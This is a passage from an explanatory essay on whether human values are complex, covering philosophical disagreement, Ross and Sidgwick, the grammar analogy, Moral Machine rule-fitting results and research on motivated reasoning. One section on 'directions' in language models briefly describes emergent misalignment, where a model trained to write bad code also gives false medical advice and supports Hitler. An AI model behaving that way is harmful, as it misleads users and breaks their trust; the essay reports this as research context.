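Chalmers thinks that all seven explanations may be partly right but that together they are incomplete. Several also apply to the sciences, so they don't explain what is different about philosophical questions. For instance, the movement of questions into new sciences explains why the questions left in philosophy are unsolved as a group, but not why these particular questions remained.

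None of these seven explanations involves correct answers that are too long to state, so each is a reason to raise q, the probability that something other than complexity prevented agreement. Low agreement in the rest of philosophy is another reason. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers 30 questions, most of them outside ethics, and on 23 the leading view had less than 60% support. Philosophers disagree about free will, time and personal identity, but hardly anyone concludes from this that the truth about time takes millions of bits to describe. Whatever causes these disagreements probably has some effect in ethics too.

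### What the attempts at a system found

Some philosophers have left more specific evidence, because they looked hard for a simple system of ethics and recorded where they got stuck. Henry Sidgwick did this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He went through the rules of ordinary morality one by one and found that each becomes vague in hard cases. For example, everyone thinks people should keep their promises, but it is less clear whether they should keep a promise they made because of a lie, or one made before circumstances changed completely. Sidgwick argued that people tend to settle such doubts, often without realising it, by choosing whatever promotes the general happiness.

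If Sidgwick was right, one principle plus facts about what makes people happy can replace a long list of rules and exceptions. The footbridge case seems to be a counterexample, since most philosophers refuse to push even though pushing would save four more lives. Sidgwick could answer that people are happier in a society where everyone is very reluctant to kill. That might explain why we have the reluctance, but not why so many people stand by it after being told that pushing would save more lives.

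Sidgwick worried about a different problem. It seemed equally evident to him that it is reasonable to pursue your own greatest happiness and that it is reasonable to pursue everyone's. The two conflict whenever duty requires a real sacrifice, unless a god or an afterlife makes up for the loss, and he did not think he could prove that one does. The first edition of his book ended with the word "failure". But his failure is poor evidence that values are complex, because two short principles take hardly more words to state than one. He lacked a reason to put one above the other, but to describe what a particular person values, it might be enough to add a number for how much more they care about themselves than about strangers.

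G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, writing in the early twentieth century, provide better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* classifies Moore as a monist at the most basic level, because he thought there was a single property of goodness, and as a pluralist about which things have it. He also thought the goodness of a whole could differ from the sum of the goodness of its parts, so that what one good thing contributes depends on what accompanies it.

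The length of a description of value depends greatly on whether the values of different goods add up or interact. If ten kinds of thing are good and their values add up, ten numbers describe them all. But if every combination can have its own value, the description needs 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 numbers, and with twenty kinds it needs more than a million. Real interactions presumably follow patterns, which would shorten the description, but a long description is still much more likely to come from the interactions than from the number of goods.

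In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross proposed a short list of duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. He called them prima facie duties because each one binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He gave no formula for deciding which duty is weightier and left this to judgment in each case. If a short formula describes how good judges weigh the duties, Ross's system is simple but incomplete. Otherwise, nearly all of the complexity is in the weighing, which he did not spell out.

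Philosophers still disagree about whether there is only one ultimate value (monism) or several (pluralism). Monism is the simpler theory, but pluralists say it is too simple to fit moral experience. For example, they argue that someone who has made the right choice can still reasonably regret what they gave up, which seems odd if they merely chose more of something over less of it. A monist can reply that a person who values only pleasure may still miss the particular pleasures of a concert they skipped. This reply is plausible for concerts, but less so for someone who broke a promise to a friend to save a stranger's life.

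Counting values is a poor way to measure complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a word such as "welfare" may seem to name one thing but actually cover several, including pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A theory in which welfare is the only value would then be monist in name only. Conversely, someone who cared about only two clearly defined things, and traded them off at a fixed rate, would be a pluralist with very simple values.

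In the 2020 survey, 53.2% of respondents favoured an objective list account of what makes a life go well, which holds that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Another 12.7% favoured hedonism or a similar view based on experience. On moral principles, 54.6% were generalists, who think that morality depends on general principles, and 33.7% were particularists, who doubt this. Supporters of virtue ethics, the most popular theory, tended to reject generalism. Many participants in the theoretical dispute therefore do not believe there is a short rule to find, so it is misleading to describe the dispute as a contest among three short rules.

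### The agreement about slavery

Sampson's *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* describes a common impression that philosophers are no closer to agreement about ethics than they were in the time of Socrates. This is true of ethical theories, but not of at least one important practice, slavery. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, whereas today it would be hard to find a moral philosopher who defends slavery. Chalmers similarly suggests that whether all people are equal may no longer be considered a big question because philosophers, like the rest of society, came to agree on it.

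Philosophers reached this agreement without settling on a theory. Consequentialists condemn slavery because of the suffering it causes, Kantians because it treats people as mere tools, and virtue ethicists because it is cruel and unjust. This gives some support to Derek Parfit's view that the best versions of rival theories lead to the same conclusions. Each group might have decided slavery was wrong first and worked out the theoretical reason afterwards. If so, people share a judgment that does not depend on any of the theories.

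Agreement does not prove that a view is true. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, examines this using Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, and a larger group will do better. If each has only a 49% chance, the majority will be wrong about 74% of the time. Smith argues that because of bias, we have no good reason to think that philosophers are more likely to be right than wrong on many of their questions.

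Her argument matters most if "human values" means moral truth, and much less if it means people's present judgments, though the history of slavery shows how much those judgments can change. A perfect description of what Aristotle's contemporaries thought about justice would have left out the injustice of slavery, which nearly everyone now considers obvious.

### The comparison with grammar

Native speakers of English say "a big red ball" and almost never "a red big ball". They agree on this immediately, but most could not explain why. Linguists have proposed several rules for the order of adjectives and still argue about them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared the study of our sense of justice to the study of grammar because people can make reliable judgments using principles they cannot state.

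If ethics is like this, we should expect people to agree about cases while philosophers disagree about theory. This would suggest that people share a rule that is hard to put into words. It would also count against explaining the disagreement about theory by saying that philosophers want different things, or that their moral judgments are mostly noise, since in either case they would disagree about cases too.

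People could agree about most moral cases and disagree about the rule behind them even if that rule is short. One reference grammar of English has more than 1,800 pages, but Noam Chomsky and his followers have tried to derive much of syntax from a single operation that combines two elements into one. Linguists agree about whether most sentences are grammatical but disagree about how complex the rules that produce them must be. Moral judgments could likewise follow from a short principle that nobody has managed to isolate. Agreement about cases at least makes the search for a moral rule fairer, because anyone who proposes one can test it against judgments that most people share.

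The comparison with grammar also has a limit. Speakers' usage determines what is grammatical in their language, so they cannot all be wrong about it, whereas people could all be wrong about slavery, and a great many were for a long time.

Disagreement about cases would instead suggest that people's values differ from one another. Suppose half of a population cares only about saving as many lives as possible and the other half cares only about never killing. The two halves would never agree about the footbridge case, but each person's values could be stated in one sentence.

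The survey figures mostly fit the pattern seen in grammar, where people agree more about cases than about theory. Agreement on moral theory is close to zero, while the agreement scores for the trolley problem, the experience machine, abortion and capital punishment are between 0.38 and 0.52. Those scores are still far below the near-unanimity among speakers about "a red big ball". More than a fifth of respondents gave neither listed answer to the trolley question, and more than a fifth would push the man off the footbridge, so some of the disagreement about theory extends to cases.

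The choice of cases also affects the result. Philosophers invent dilemmas because they are hard, and nobody surveys philosophers on whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Agreement is probably much higher across all the situations people face than in the table. But selection can also favor cases that people agree on. The experience machine became famous because most people refuse it, which makes it a good objection to hedonism but means it doesn't represent moral questions in general.

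Eating animals and immortality fit the grammar pattern worst. Younger philosophers are noticeably more likely to favour veganism, so the dispute about animals may be a change in progress, as the dispute over slavery once was. Immortality is harder to explain this way. The question is about what respondents would choose for themselves, so the even split may mean that some want to live forever and others don't.

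## Complexity distinguished from variety, difficulty and inconsistency

People who want to live forever and people who don't will keep disagreeing about immortality, even if each person's wish fits in a sentence. Their values vary, which is different from being complex. Values can also easily be mistaken for complex because a simple rule is hard to apply, because one person's values are inconsistent, or because values have many dimensions. Variety or any of these three could keep people arguing even if everyone's values had a short description.

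### Test cases

Suppose one person wants as many people as possible to exist and another wants as few as possible. They will never agree about population policy, yet each person's values can be stated in one line, and the two statements differ only by a minus sign. Variety can also make a population's values long to describe even when each person's values are simple. If each of eight billion people held one of these two views at random, a record of who held which would take about eight billion bits. Philosophers who look for a theory of the good are not trying to compile such a record, so its length wouldn't show that their theories are too short.

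The board game Go illustrates difficulty. Its rules fit on a page, but experts have disputed good play for centuries. Professionals long taught that invading a corner very early was a mistake, until programs that had learned by playing against themselves began to do it and win. A short program could in principle settle every such dispute by playing out all possible continuations, but in practice it would never finish, because Go has far more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms. Description length doesn't include running time, so by that measure perfect play at Go is simple.

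"Maximise happiness" might be simple in the same way. Two utilitarians can disagree about the minimum wage because economies are hard to predict. But whoever writes a thought experiment stipulates the results, so readers don't have to predict them. Everyone who considers the footbridge case knows that pushing the man will kill him and save five others.

Inconsistent values can be simple too. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent ranking of drinks, but these preferences take only a few words to describe. In contrast, a consistent but arbitrary ranking of 1,000 songs needs a long description. There are 1,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes log2(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits.

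Inconsistent judgments could cause lasting disagreement about theory. Many people think that it is right to switch the trolley, that it is wrong to push the man, and that there is no important difference between the two acts. These judgments conflict, so at least one must be given up. Someone who gives up the judgment about switching can adopt a rule against killing, and someone who gives up the one about pushing can aim to save the most lives. Someone who decides that there is an important difference can distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect. Each of these positions can be stated briefly, yet people who started with identical judgments could argue about them indefinitely.

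The dimensions of a person's values are the separate quantities their judgments depend on. The number of dimensions doesn't determine how complex the values are. The total happiness of eight billion people depends on eight billion quantities, but the rule for calculating it is short, since you just add them up. A film critic's rating is a single number, yet explaining how she arrives at it might take a book.

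Having many dimensions still gives people more to argue about. Suppose two people agree about what is better on each of k dimensions but give the dimensions different weights. They are certain to agree only when one option is better on every dimension. If each option is equally likely to be better on each dimension, independently of the others, the chance of this is:

2 × (1/2)^k

That is one in two for two dimensions and one in 512 for ten. In all other comparisons, the answer may depend on the weights.

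A complex rule produces no disagreement about cases if everyone shares it. English speakers agree that the past tense of "go" is "went" and that the past tense of "buy" is "bought", although it takes a long list to cover all the irregular verbs. Disagreement begins when people try to replace the complex rule with a simple one, because different simple rules fit different parts of it.

| If only this is true | Agreement about theory | Agreement about cases with stipulated facts |
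|---|---|---|
| People's values vary | low | low |
| A simple rule is hard to apply | can be high | high |
| Each person's values are inconsistent | low | moderate, and answers change with wording or order |
| Values have many dimensions | high about what is good, low about weights | certain only when one option is better in every way |
| Everyone shares one long rule | low | high |

Philosophers agree more about cases than about theory. This counts against variety as the whole explanation for their disagreement, and fits either complexity or inconsistency. Inconsistency probably explains some of the disagreement. Philosophers in the 2020 survey gave different pairs of answers to the trolley and footbridge questions depending on which they saw first. Someone following a rule, however long, should give the same answers in either order.

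### Separate desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that the history of the human brain gives a reason, independent of disagreement, to expect human values to be complex. Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of a gene its carriers pass on, including through their relatives. Yet people use condoms, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

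Yudkowsky accepts that a creature with fitness as its only goal is possible. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no descendants, and it would stop eating sweets if they reduced its chances of reproducing. But evolution could not redesign brains from scratch, and animals learned from immediate rewards long before any could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't foresee that eating fat now will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but the fat can taste good straight away. Selection for fitness alone therefore produced separate rewards for eating, sex, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and much else, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, because this required a far smaller change to the brain than replacing all those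 rewards with one abstract goal.

This is a good explanation of why people have several basic desires, but it doesn't establish how long a description of them would be. "A thousand" is a figure of speech. Twenty definitions and twenty numbers would be enough to describe twenty desires of fixed strength.

Another objection is that evolution itself is the short rule. In an online debate, *Complexity based moral values*, one participant argues that a rough simulation of evolution would be a fairly short program. Even if only one simulated society in a trillion developed principles we would call moral, specifying which one would add only 40 bits, because 2^40 is about a trillion. Another participant replies that physics can contain objects much more complex than physics itself, and that human values probably include details such as which foods taste good and which people look attractive. The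 reply seems stronger, because 40 bits might pick out a society with some idea of fairness, but picking out one with our particular values could take far more. Nobody could run the simulation, so it would be no more useful than the program that plays perfect Go.

Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake is more direct evidence, because it starts from what people seem to want rather than how they came to want it. The full list has 18 groups of goods and includes, besides those mentioned earlier, health, self-expression, peace, wisdom, and harmony in one's own life. The text is only about 600 characters long, or 5,000 bits, and an editor could shorten it because several entries overlap, such as "happiness" and "contentment".

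But the list is not a complete description of anyone's values. Frankena did not define the goods in it or say how much of one is worth giving up for another, and his "etc." leaves room for more. "Just distribution of goods and evils" also depends on the other entries, because it is about how people share all the other goods, so nobody can evaluate it separately and add it to the total. "Morally good dispositions" presupposes an account of what is morally good, which is a large part of what philosophers were looking for.

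### Complex values and simple outcomes

A simple world might fully satisfy complex values. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues this in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", or matter arranged to experience pleasure. As long as it can't do this, the alien behaves much like anyone else. But if it gives its values to a superintelligent machine, the machine will fill the universe with orgasmium. The result is simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

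Humans may be a little like the alien. Dai suggests that most of our values don't scale well with resources. A person can enjoy only so many friendships, for example, and owning a second galaxy would not help much. If a few other values do scale, they will dominate the future of anyone with vast resources. A machine with only those few values might then give people almost everything they want, and someone could perhaps write those values down by hand.

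This depends on the values being added together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendship is worth at most 100 and happiness can reach a billion. A machine that ignores friendship loses about one part in ten million if total value is friendship + happiness, but it may lose everything if total value is friendship × happiness. Dai points out that the machine would need to include any value that interacts with the scalable ones in this way. He is unsure whether only a few human values scale, but presents the possibility as worth investigating.

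Simple values can also lead to complicated outcomes. "Make the world as complex as possible" is a short instruction with intricate results. The opening post of *Complexity based moral values* suggests that people value something like this, which would explain why enjoying art seems better than getting pleasure from a wire and a battery. A critic replies that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple. Nobody would be pleased to hear that you are happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars you passed this morning is prime. Valuing complex things is therefore different from having complex values, and it might even make people's values easier to describe.

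### Measuring the length of a moral rule

The most direct measurement so far comes from Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where people from more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups could include any of twenty characters, such as a girl, a doctor, a criminal or a dog, and could be crossing legally or illegally.

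They began with simple rules. One gave each kind of character a weight and added up the weights on each side. Another ignored the characters and had just two penalties, one for making the car swerve and one for crossing illegally. A hybrid rule used both. Each rule gives the two sides values v_left and v_right, and predicts that people will save the left side with probability:

P(left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

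Equal values give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The researchers also trained a neural network, which could combine the same information in any way that improved its predictions. They tested the rules and the network on dilemmas they had kept out of the training data.

| Rule | Weights | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two penalties | 2 | 63.0% |
| Sum of characters | 20 | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% |
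| Hybrid and six added principles | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final rule | 211 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | – | 80.4% |

The last row is a rough upper limit because people gave different answers to the same dilemma, so no rule that looks only at the dilemma can predict every answer.

The hybrid rule did almost as well as the network. Guessing would be right half the time. The network improved on that by 26.8 percentage points, and the hybrid rule improved on it by 25.6 points with only 22 numbers. The remaining 1.2 points required another 189 weights.

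To find out what the hybrid rule was missing, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. The dilemmas where they differed most from the raw data were less useful, because those differences were often noise. In one dilemma, for example, more than 99% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans.

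Comparing the hybrid rule with the network revealed a serious mistake in the rule. When saving a person who was crossing illegally meant swerving into an animal that was crossing legally, the penalties for illegal crossing and for swerving could together outweigh the difference in value between a human and an animal. In one of these dilemmas, the rule predicted that 70% of people would make a choice that only 30% made. The researchers therefore added a principle that humans come before animals, and five others for contrasts such as young against old. They then added finer contrasts and combinations of these with the crossing signal and the car's direction.

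They also had to make an exception for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants saved a criminal over a dog 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with 79% to 91% for other humans. Some other effects can't come from adding up weights. When a girl was crossing illegally in front of the car, 66% of Moral Machine participants saved her over an old woman, but only 53% did when each had another woman with her. Adding the same person to both sides shouldn't change the difference between their sums. The researchers suggest that people excuse children for breaking the rules unless an adult is there.

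The final rule is still fairly short. Besides the original 22 weights, it has 21 sets of nine, and in each set three weights are differences between the other six. That leaves at most 148 independent numbers. At about 11 bits each, enough for three decimal places, they take up about 1,600 bits, the same as roughly 200 typed characters.

That total excludes the meaning of words such as "girl" and "criminal", which the rule uses without defining. The total also depends on having the right concepts. Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select from 1,562 features, which were characters, penalties and combinations of them. It kept 181 features and predicted 75.8% of decisions. The 28-weight rule was shorter and slightly more accurate because it included general contrasts that the procedure could not build from combinations of two or three features.

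This gives some support to both sides. A very short rule captures most of what anyone could predict about these judgments, but a machine that used the rule would sometimes kill a person to spare an animal when most people would do the opposite. A rule can therefore be accurate on average and still make serious mistakes because of a small omission.

The results combine the choices of a huge number of people, so some of the apparent complexity may be variety among them. If half the participants always saved the larger group and the other half never swerved, a rule for the average would need both considerations, though each person used only one. Averaging could also hide complexity by cancelling out individual quirks.

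*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by modelling each person separately. In two studies, 15 and 40 participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on four or five facts about each. A simple weighted sum of the facts predicted 90% of choices in the first study and 89% in the second, while a standard neural network predicted 89% and 86%. A model in which people apply a separate rule to each fact predicted 90% in both.

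The rules differed from person to person. One participant cared mainly about how much a patient drank and whether the patient had any dependents, and gave much less weight to the difference between one dependent and two. The years a transplant would add mattered to this participant only if the patient had no dependents. These results suggest that people can have short rules and still disagree, though a network trained on one person's choices has far less data for learning subtle patterns.

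Both experiments cover a tiny part of morality, and the researchers chose which facts participants saw. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that many people explain their kidney decisions with rules, but warns that covering every moral situation might take an infeasibly large number of them. The total number of bits could be enormous if each area of life needs its own 1,600, or small if the same few principles work everywhere, and experiments in one area can't show which is true.

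*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model that researchers trained on a broader collection of 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated Americans. Many people find its responses to dilemmas intuitive. Delphi is a description of those judgments, but because it is a large neural network, its size sets only a loose upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

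Other researchers have tried to compress people's preferences between chatbot answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as finding a limited number of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) described each of seven collections of such choices with 32 features, of which about four applied to a typical comparison. Predictions based on those features improved on chance by 67% as much as those of a much less transparent model. But many features concern style, such as whether an answer uses headings, so they are only weak evidence about moral values. The written principles are also short partly because the language model that applies them already encodes what their words mean.

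### One direction for goodness

The same problem came up in a 2026 exchange about what researchers have found inside language models. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A "direction" is a pattern in those numbers that often corresponds to a concept, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it.

The exchange began with Gunnar Zarncke's post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. Zarncke argues that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, so a machine would need far fewer examples to learn what people value. A commenter cited emergent misalignment as further evidence, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. A model trained to write bad code may also give false medical advice and support Hitler, and often one or a few directions in the model's internal space control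 the change. The commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality occupies an extremely small part of that space.

Another commenter replied that such a direction shows only where the model's current internal state falls on a scale of goodness that the model has already learned. The model probably also has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but that doesn't mean a single 16-bit number could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them.

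The reply is right. Any consistent ranking of outcomes, however complicated, can produce a single score for each one, so we should expect to find something like a goodness direction whether values are simple or complex. The discovery that one direction controls so many kinds of bad behaviour does suggest that the model connects them, but the connection could be a long list of learned associations.

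The first commenter agreed that the direction does not describe goodness by itself and that the model's idea of goodness presumably lies in the weights the direction affects. But the commenter argued that there can't be too many of those weights, because some of these models have only eight billion parameters and also know about a great many other things. At eight bits per parameter, a decent approximation of goodness must fit into eight gigabytes. This upper limit is valid, but eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, and even a million bits would be far too many for a simple theory of ethics.

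The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten dimensions would explain most of the variation in how people rate actions. Even if this is correct, each dimension might take a long time to describe, as a later reply acknowledged. Another participant pointed out that people can acquire complicated values even if only a few simple inborn rewards guide their learning, because they learn from complicated experiences.

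How much a listener needs to be told depends heavily on what they already know. Computer scientists write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input. If x is the concept of goodness and y is everything a language model has learned from human writing, K(x | y) could be small, since a few words or a single direction in the model's internal representations may be enough to pick the concept out. K(x), the length without y as input, could still be very large, because an alien without that background knowledge would need it explained too.

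## Motivated reasoning as an explanation of disagreement

A landlord and a tenant may both want rents to be fair and still disagree for years about whether the city should cap them. Each notices the arguments that help their own side, looks harder for flaws in the other side's arguments, and ends up sincerely convinced. If moral philosophers do something similar, they could disagree for centuries even though they all value the same simple thing.

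The standard definition of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who wrote in 1990 that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain that when people think something over, they usually want to be right and may also want a particular answer. A coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy wants to know whether the claim is true, but also wants it to be false. The reasoning counts as motivated if the second desire outweighs the first.

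As an explanation of nonconvergence, the claim has three parts:

1. People reach moral conclusions through interest, loyalty or gut reaction, and then find arguments for them.
2. Training in philosophy does not prevent this.
3. The interests, loyalties and reactions differ enough between philosophers to keep them apart.

The third part is easy to overlook. A bias that everyone shares produces agreement, and the agreement may well be mistaken.

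### From a gut reaction to an argument

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives the best-known account of how this might work. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the two will suffer emotionally, though the story rules that out. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong, a reaction Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

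His social intuitionist model has six links:

1. Someone hears about an act and instantly feels approval or disapproval, and a moral judgment comes with the feeling.
2. They search for arguments to support the judgment they have already made.
3. They put these arguments to other people, who sometimes change their minds, mainly because the words trigger new feelings in them.
4. The judgments of friends and allies influence them directly, without any argument.
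5. Occasionally they reason their way to a judgment that overrides the feeling, mostly when the feeling is weak.
6. Occasionally they imagine the situation from someone else's side and have a new feeling that competes with the first.

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgments, so a person arguing about morality is more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge. His model predicts that friends will tend to converge if at least one of them had no strong feeling to begin with, but that two people with strong opposite feelings, about abortion for example, may move further apart as each hears the other's arguments and thinks of replies.

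Haidt and two colleagues had earlier asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but usually still called the acts wrong. Their judgments correlated more strongly with how much it would bother them to watch the acts than with what they said about harm. This is only a correlation, and Haidt himself warns against reading too much into correlations when he discusses rival theories. For example, people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but that belief may be a cause of their opposition or a result of it.

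Critics have questioned whether the dumbfounded participants lacked reasons. In 2015 the psychologist Edward Royzman and two colleagues reported that many people did not believe sex between siblings would be harmless, even though the story said it was. These people had a reason, but the interviewer had ruled it out. An act can also be wrong because it was risky, even if it ended well, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. And people who can't explain a judgment may still be following a rule, as English speakers are when they reject "a red big ball". So although moral dumbfounding is good evidence that people can't report the basis of their judgments, it is weak evidence that those judgments have no basis.

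The psychologist Cordelia Fine makes a different objection in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* She argues that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgment, and that an automatic reaction may be the product of earlier reasoning. For example, someone who gave up meat because of an argument may years later feel disgusted by the smell of bacon. Haidt also allows for exceptions, and he names philosophers as one of the few groups that researchers have found to reason well. His model is therefore least certain to apply to philosophers, whose disagreement we are trying to explain.

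Even if the model does apply to moral philosophers, it casts more doubt on their theories than on their gut reactions. A theory made up afterwards to defend a gut reaction is poor evidence of what a person values, but the reaction itself may be good evidence. The model gives no reason to expect these reactions to come from one simple principle. It helps to explain away the disagreement only if the reactions distort some simpler underlying value.

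### Principles that change with the victim

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people pick general principles to suit the verdict they want. They had 88 Californian students read a version of the footbridge case in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half the students read that the man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic, while the other half read that he was called Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students then rated the act and several general principles, such as never killing the innocent even when the result would be better.

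Liberals gave more consequentialist answers when the victim had the stereotypically White name, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. The researchers found the same pattern among 176 students and members of the public who read versions of a story about a crowded lifeboat that differed only in the victim's name.

These liberals might have thought that race should count, perhaps because of past injustice. To check, the researchers gave both versions of the trolley story to 38 more students. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject sacrificing him and then rejected sacrificing Chip too, while those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both sacrifices. The correlation between students' first and second answers was 0.98. Every student wrote that race should not affect the decision, so the liberals had made a mistake by their own standards.

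Conservatives showed a similar bias in an experiment with 144 students early in the Iraq War. They were more willing to accept the foreseeable deaths of Iraqi civilians in an American attack than the deaths of American civilians in an Iraqi attack, while liberals showed no reliable difference. In the last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words or words about diversity. The patriotic group then found Iraqi deaths somewhat more acceptable, averaging 4.17 against 3.59 on a seven-point scale.

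The samples were small, and in four of the five experiments the main result had a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05, which only just meets the usual standard for significance. Experiments that try to change people's attitudes with a few words also have a poor record of replication. The general finding is believable, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The participants also weren't philosophers, and nobody held them to a principle they had defended before. A philosopher who has published arguments against consequentialism can't temporarily adopt it without others noticing.

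### Errors without a motive

Some mistakes in moral judgment don't come from wanting a particular conclusion. People have no stake in which of two thought experiments they read first, yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order changed philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Participants who had just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley were more likely to also condemn diverting the trolley onto another track.

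The order also seemed to change which principles philosophers accepted. In a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the distinction between means and side effects, known as the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who read the footbridge case first. The researchers also asked about a pair of moral luck cases, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who doesn't. When the order of both pairs favoured treating the cases within each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders favoured treating them alike. Philosophers with doctorates and a background in ethics were hardly more stable, at 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel's simplest interpretation is that philosophers' skill here lies in finding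 principles to justify judgments that have other causes.

In 2015 the same two researchers published a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 participants who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. The researchers told half the participants to think about different versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Neither this nor expertise reduced the effects of order. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second.

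Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between saving some of the people in a disaster for certain and gambling on saving all of them. Among the philosophers, 79% gambled when the question described how many people would die, and 32% did when it described how many would be saved, although the numbers were equivalent.

But the order of the cases did not have the same effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect in the replication. Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who read it second. Only 66 of the philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. So there is strong evidence that order affects philosophers' judgments about these cases, and mixed evidence that they then choose principles to match.

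Order effects probably explain little of the long disagreement. Philosophers meet the same cases many times in different orders, so the effects should make individuals waver without dividing them into lasting camps. If a whole profession meets the cases in one order, the effects may produce false agreement. In a comment below Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that this happened with Thomson's looping track case, because most philosophers first read about it alongside the ordinary trolley case. When he showed students a looping case after a bridge case, most of those who voted thought it was wrong to kill the one person. Schwitzgebel replies that he and Cushman looked quickly at published papers and saw no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

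### Whether skill makes people more biased

If people reason like lawyers, better reasoners should be better at defending what they already think, and philosophers might be the least likely to agree. The most famous evidence for this comes from Kahan (2017) and three colleagues, who asked Americans to interpret the results of an imaginary study. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but the cream appears to work because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly. When the researchers presented the same figures as the results of a gun control law, the interpretations of highly numerate people were more politically divided than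 everyone else's. Kahan calls this effect motivated numeracy.

The effect has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment on five political topics with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many people as in the original. People who were better with numbers gave more correct answers whether or not they liked the result. Stagnaro and colleagues also list earlier attempts by other teams, of which one replicated the effect, six failed to, and three had mixed results.

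That count depends on what qualifies as a replication. One of the six listed failures, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024), reports reproducing the effect among 746 people, but without greater polarisation among the most numerate. Another, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant differences between 1,114 Democrats and Republicans on any question about the pandemic. The interpretation is also disputed. *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) argues that Kahan's mechanism involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". Someone who checks the arithmetic only when their first impression is unwelcome is selectively careful, but may still do the arithmetic correctly.

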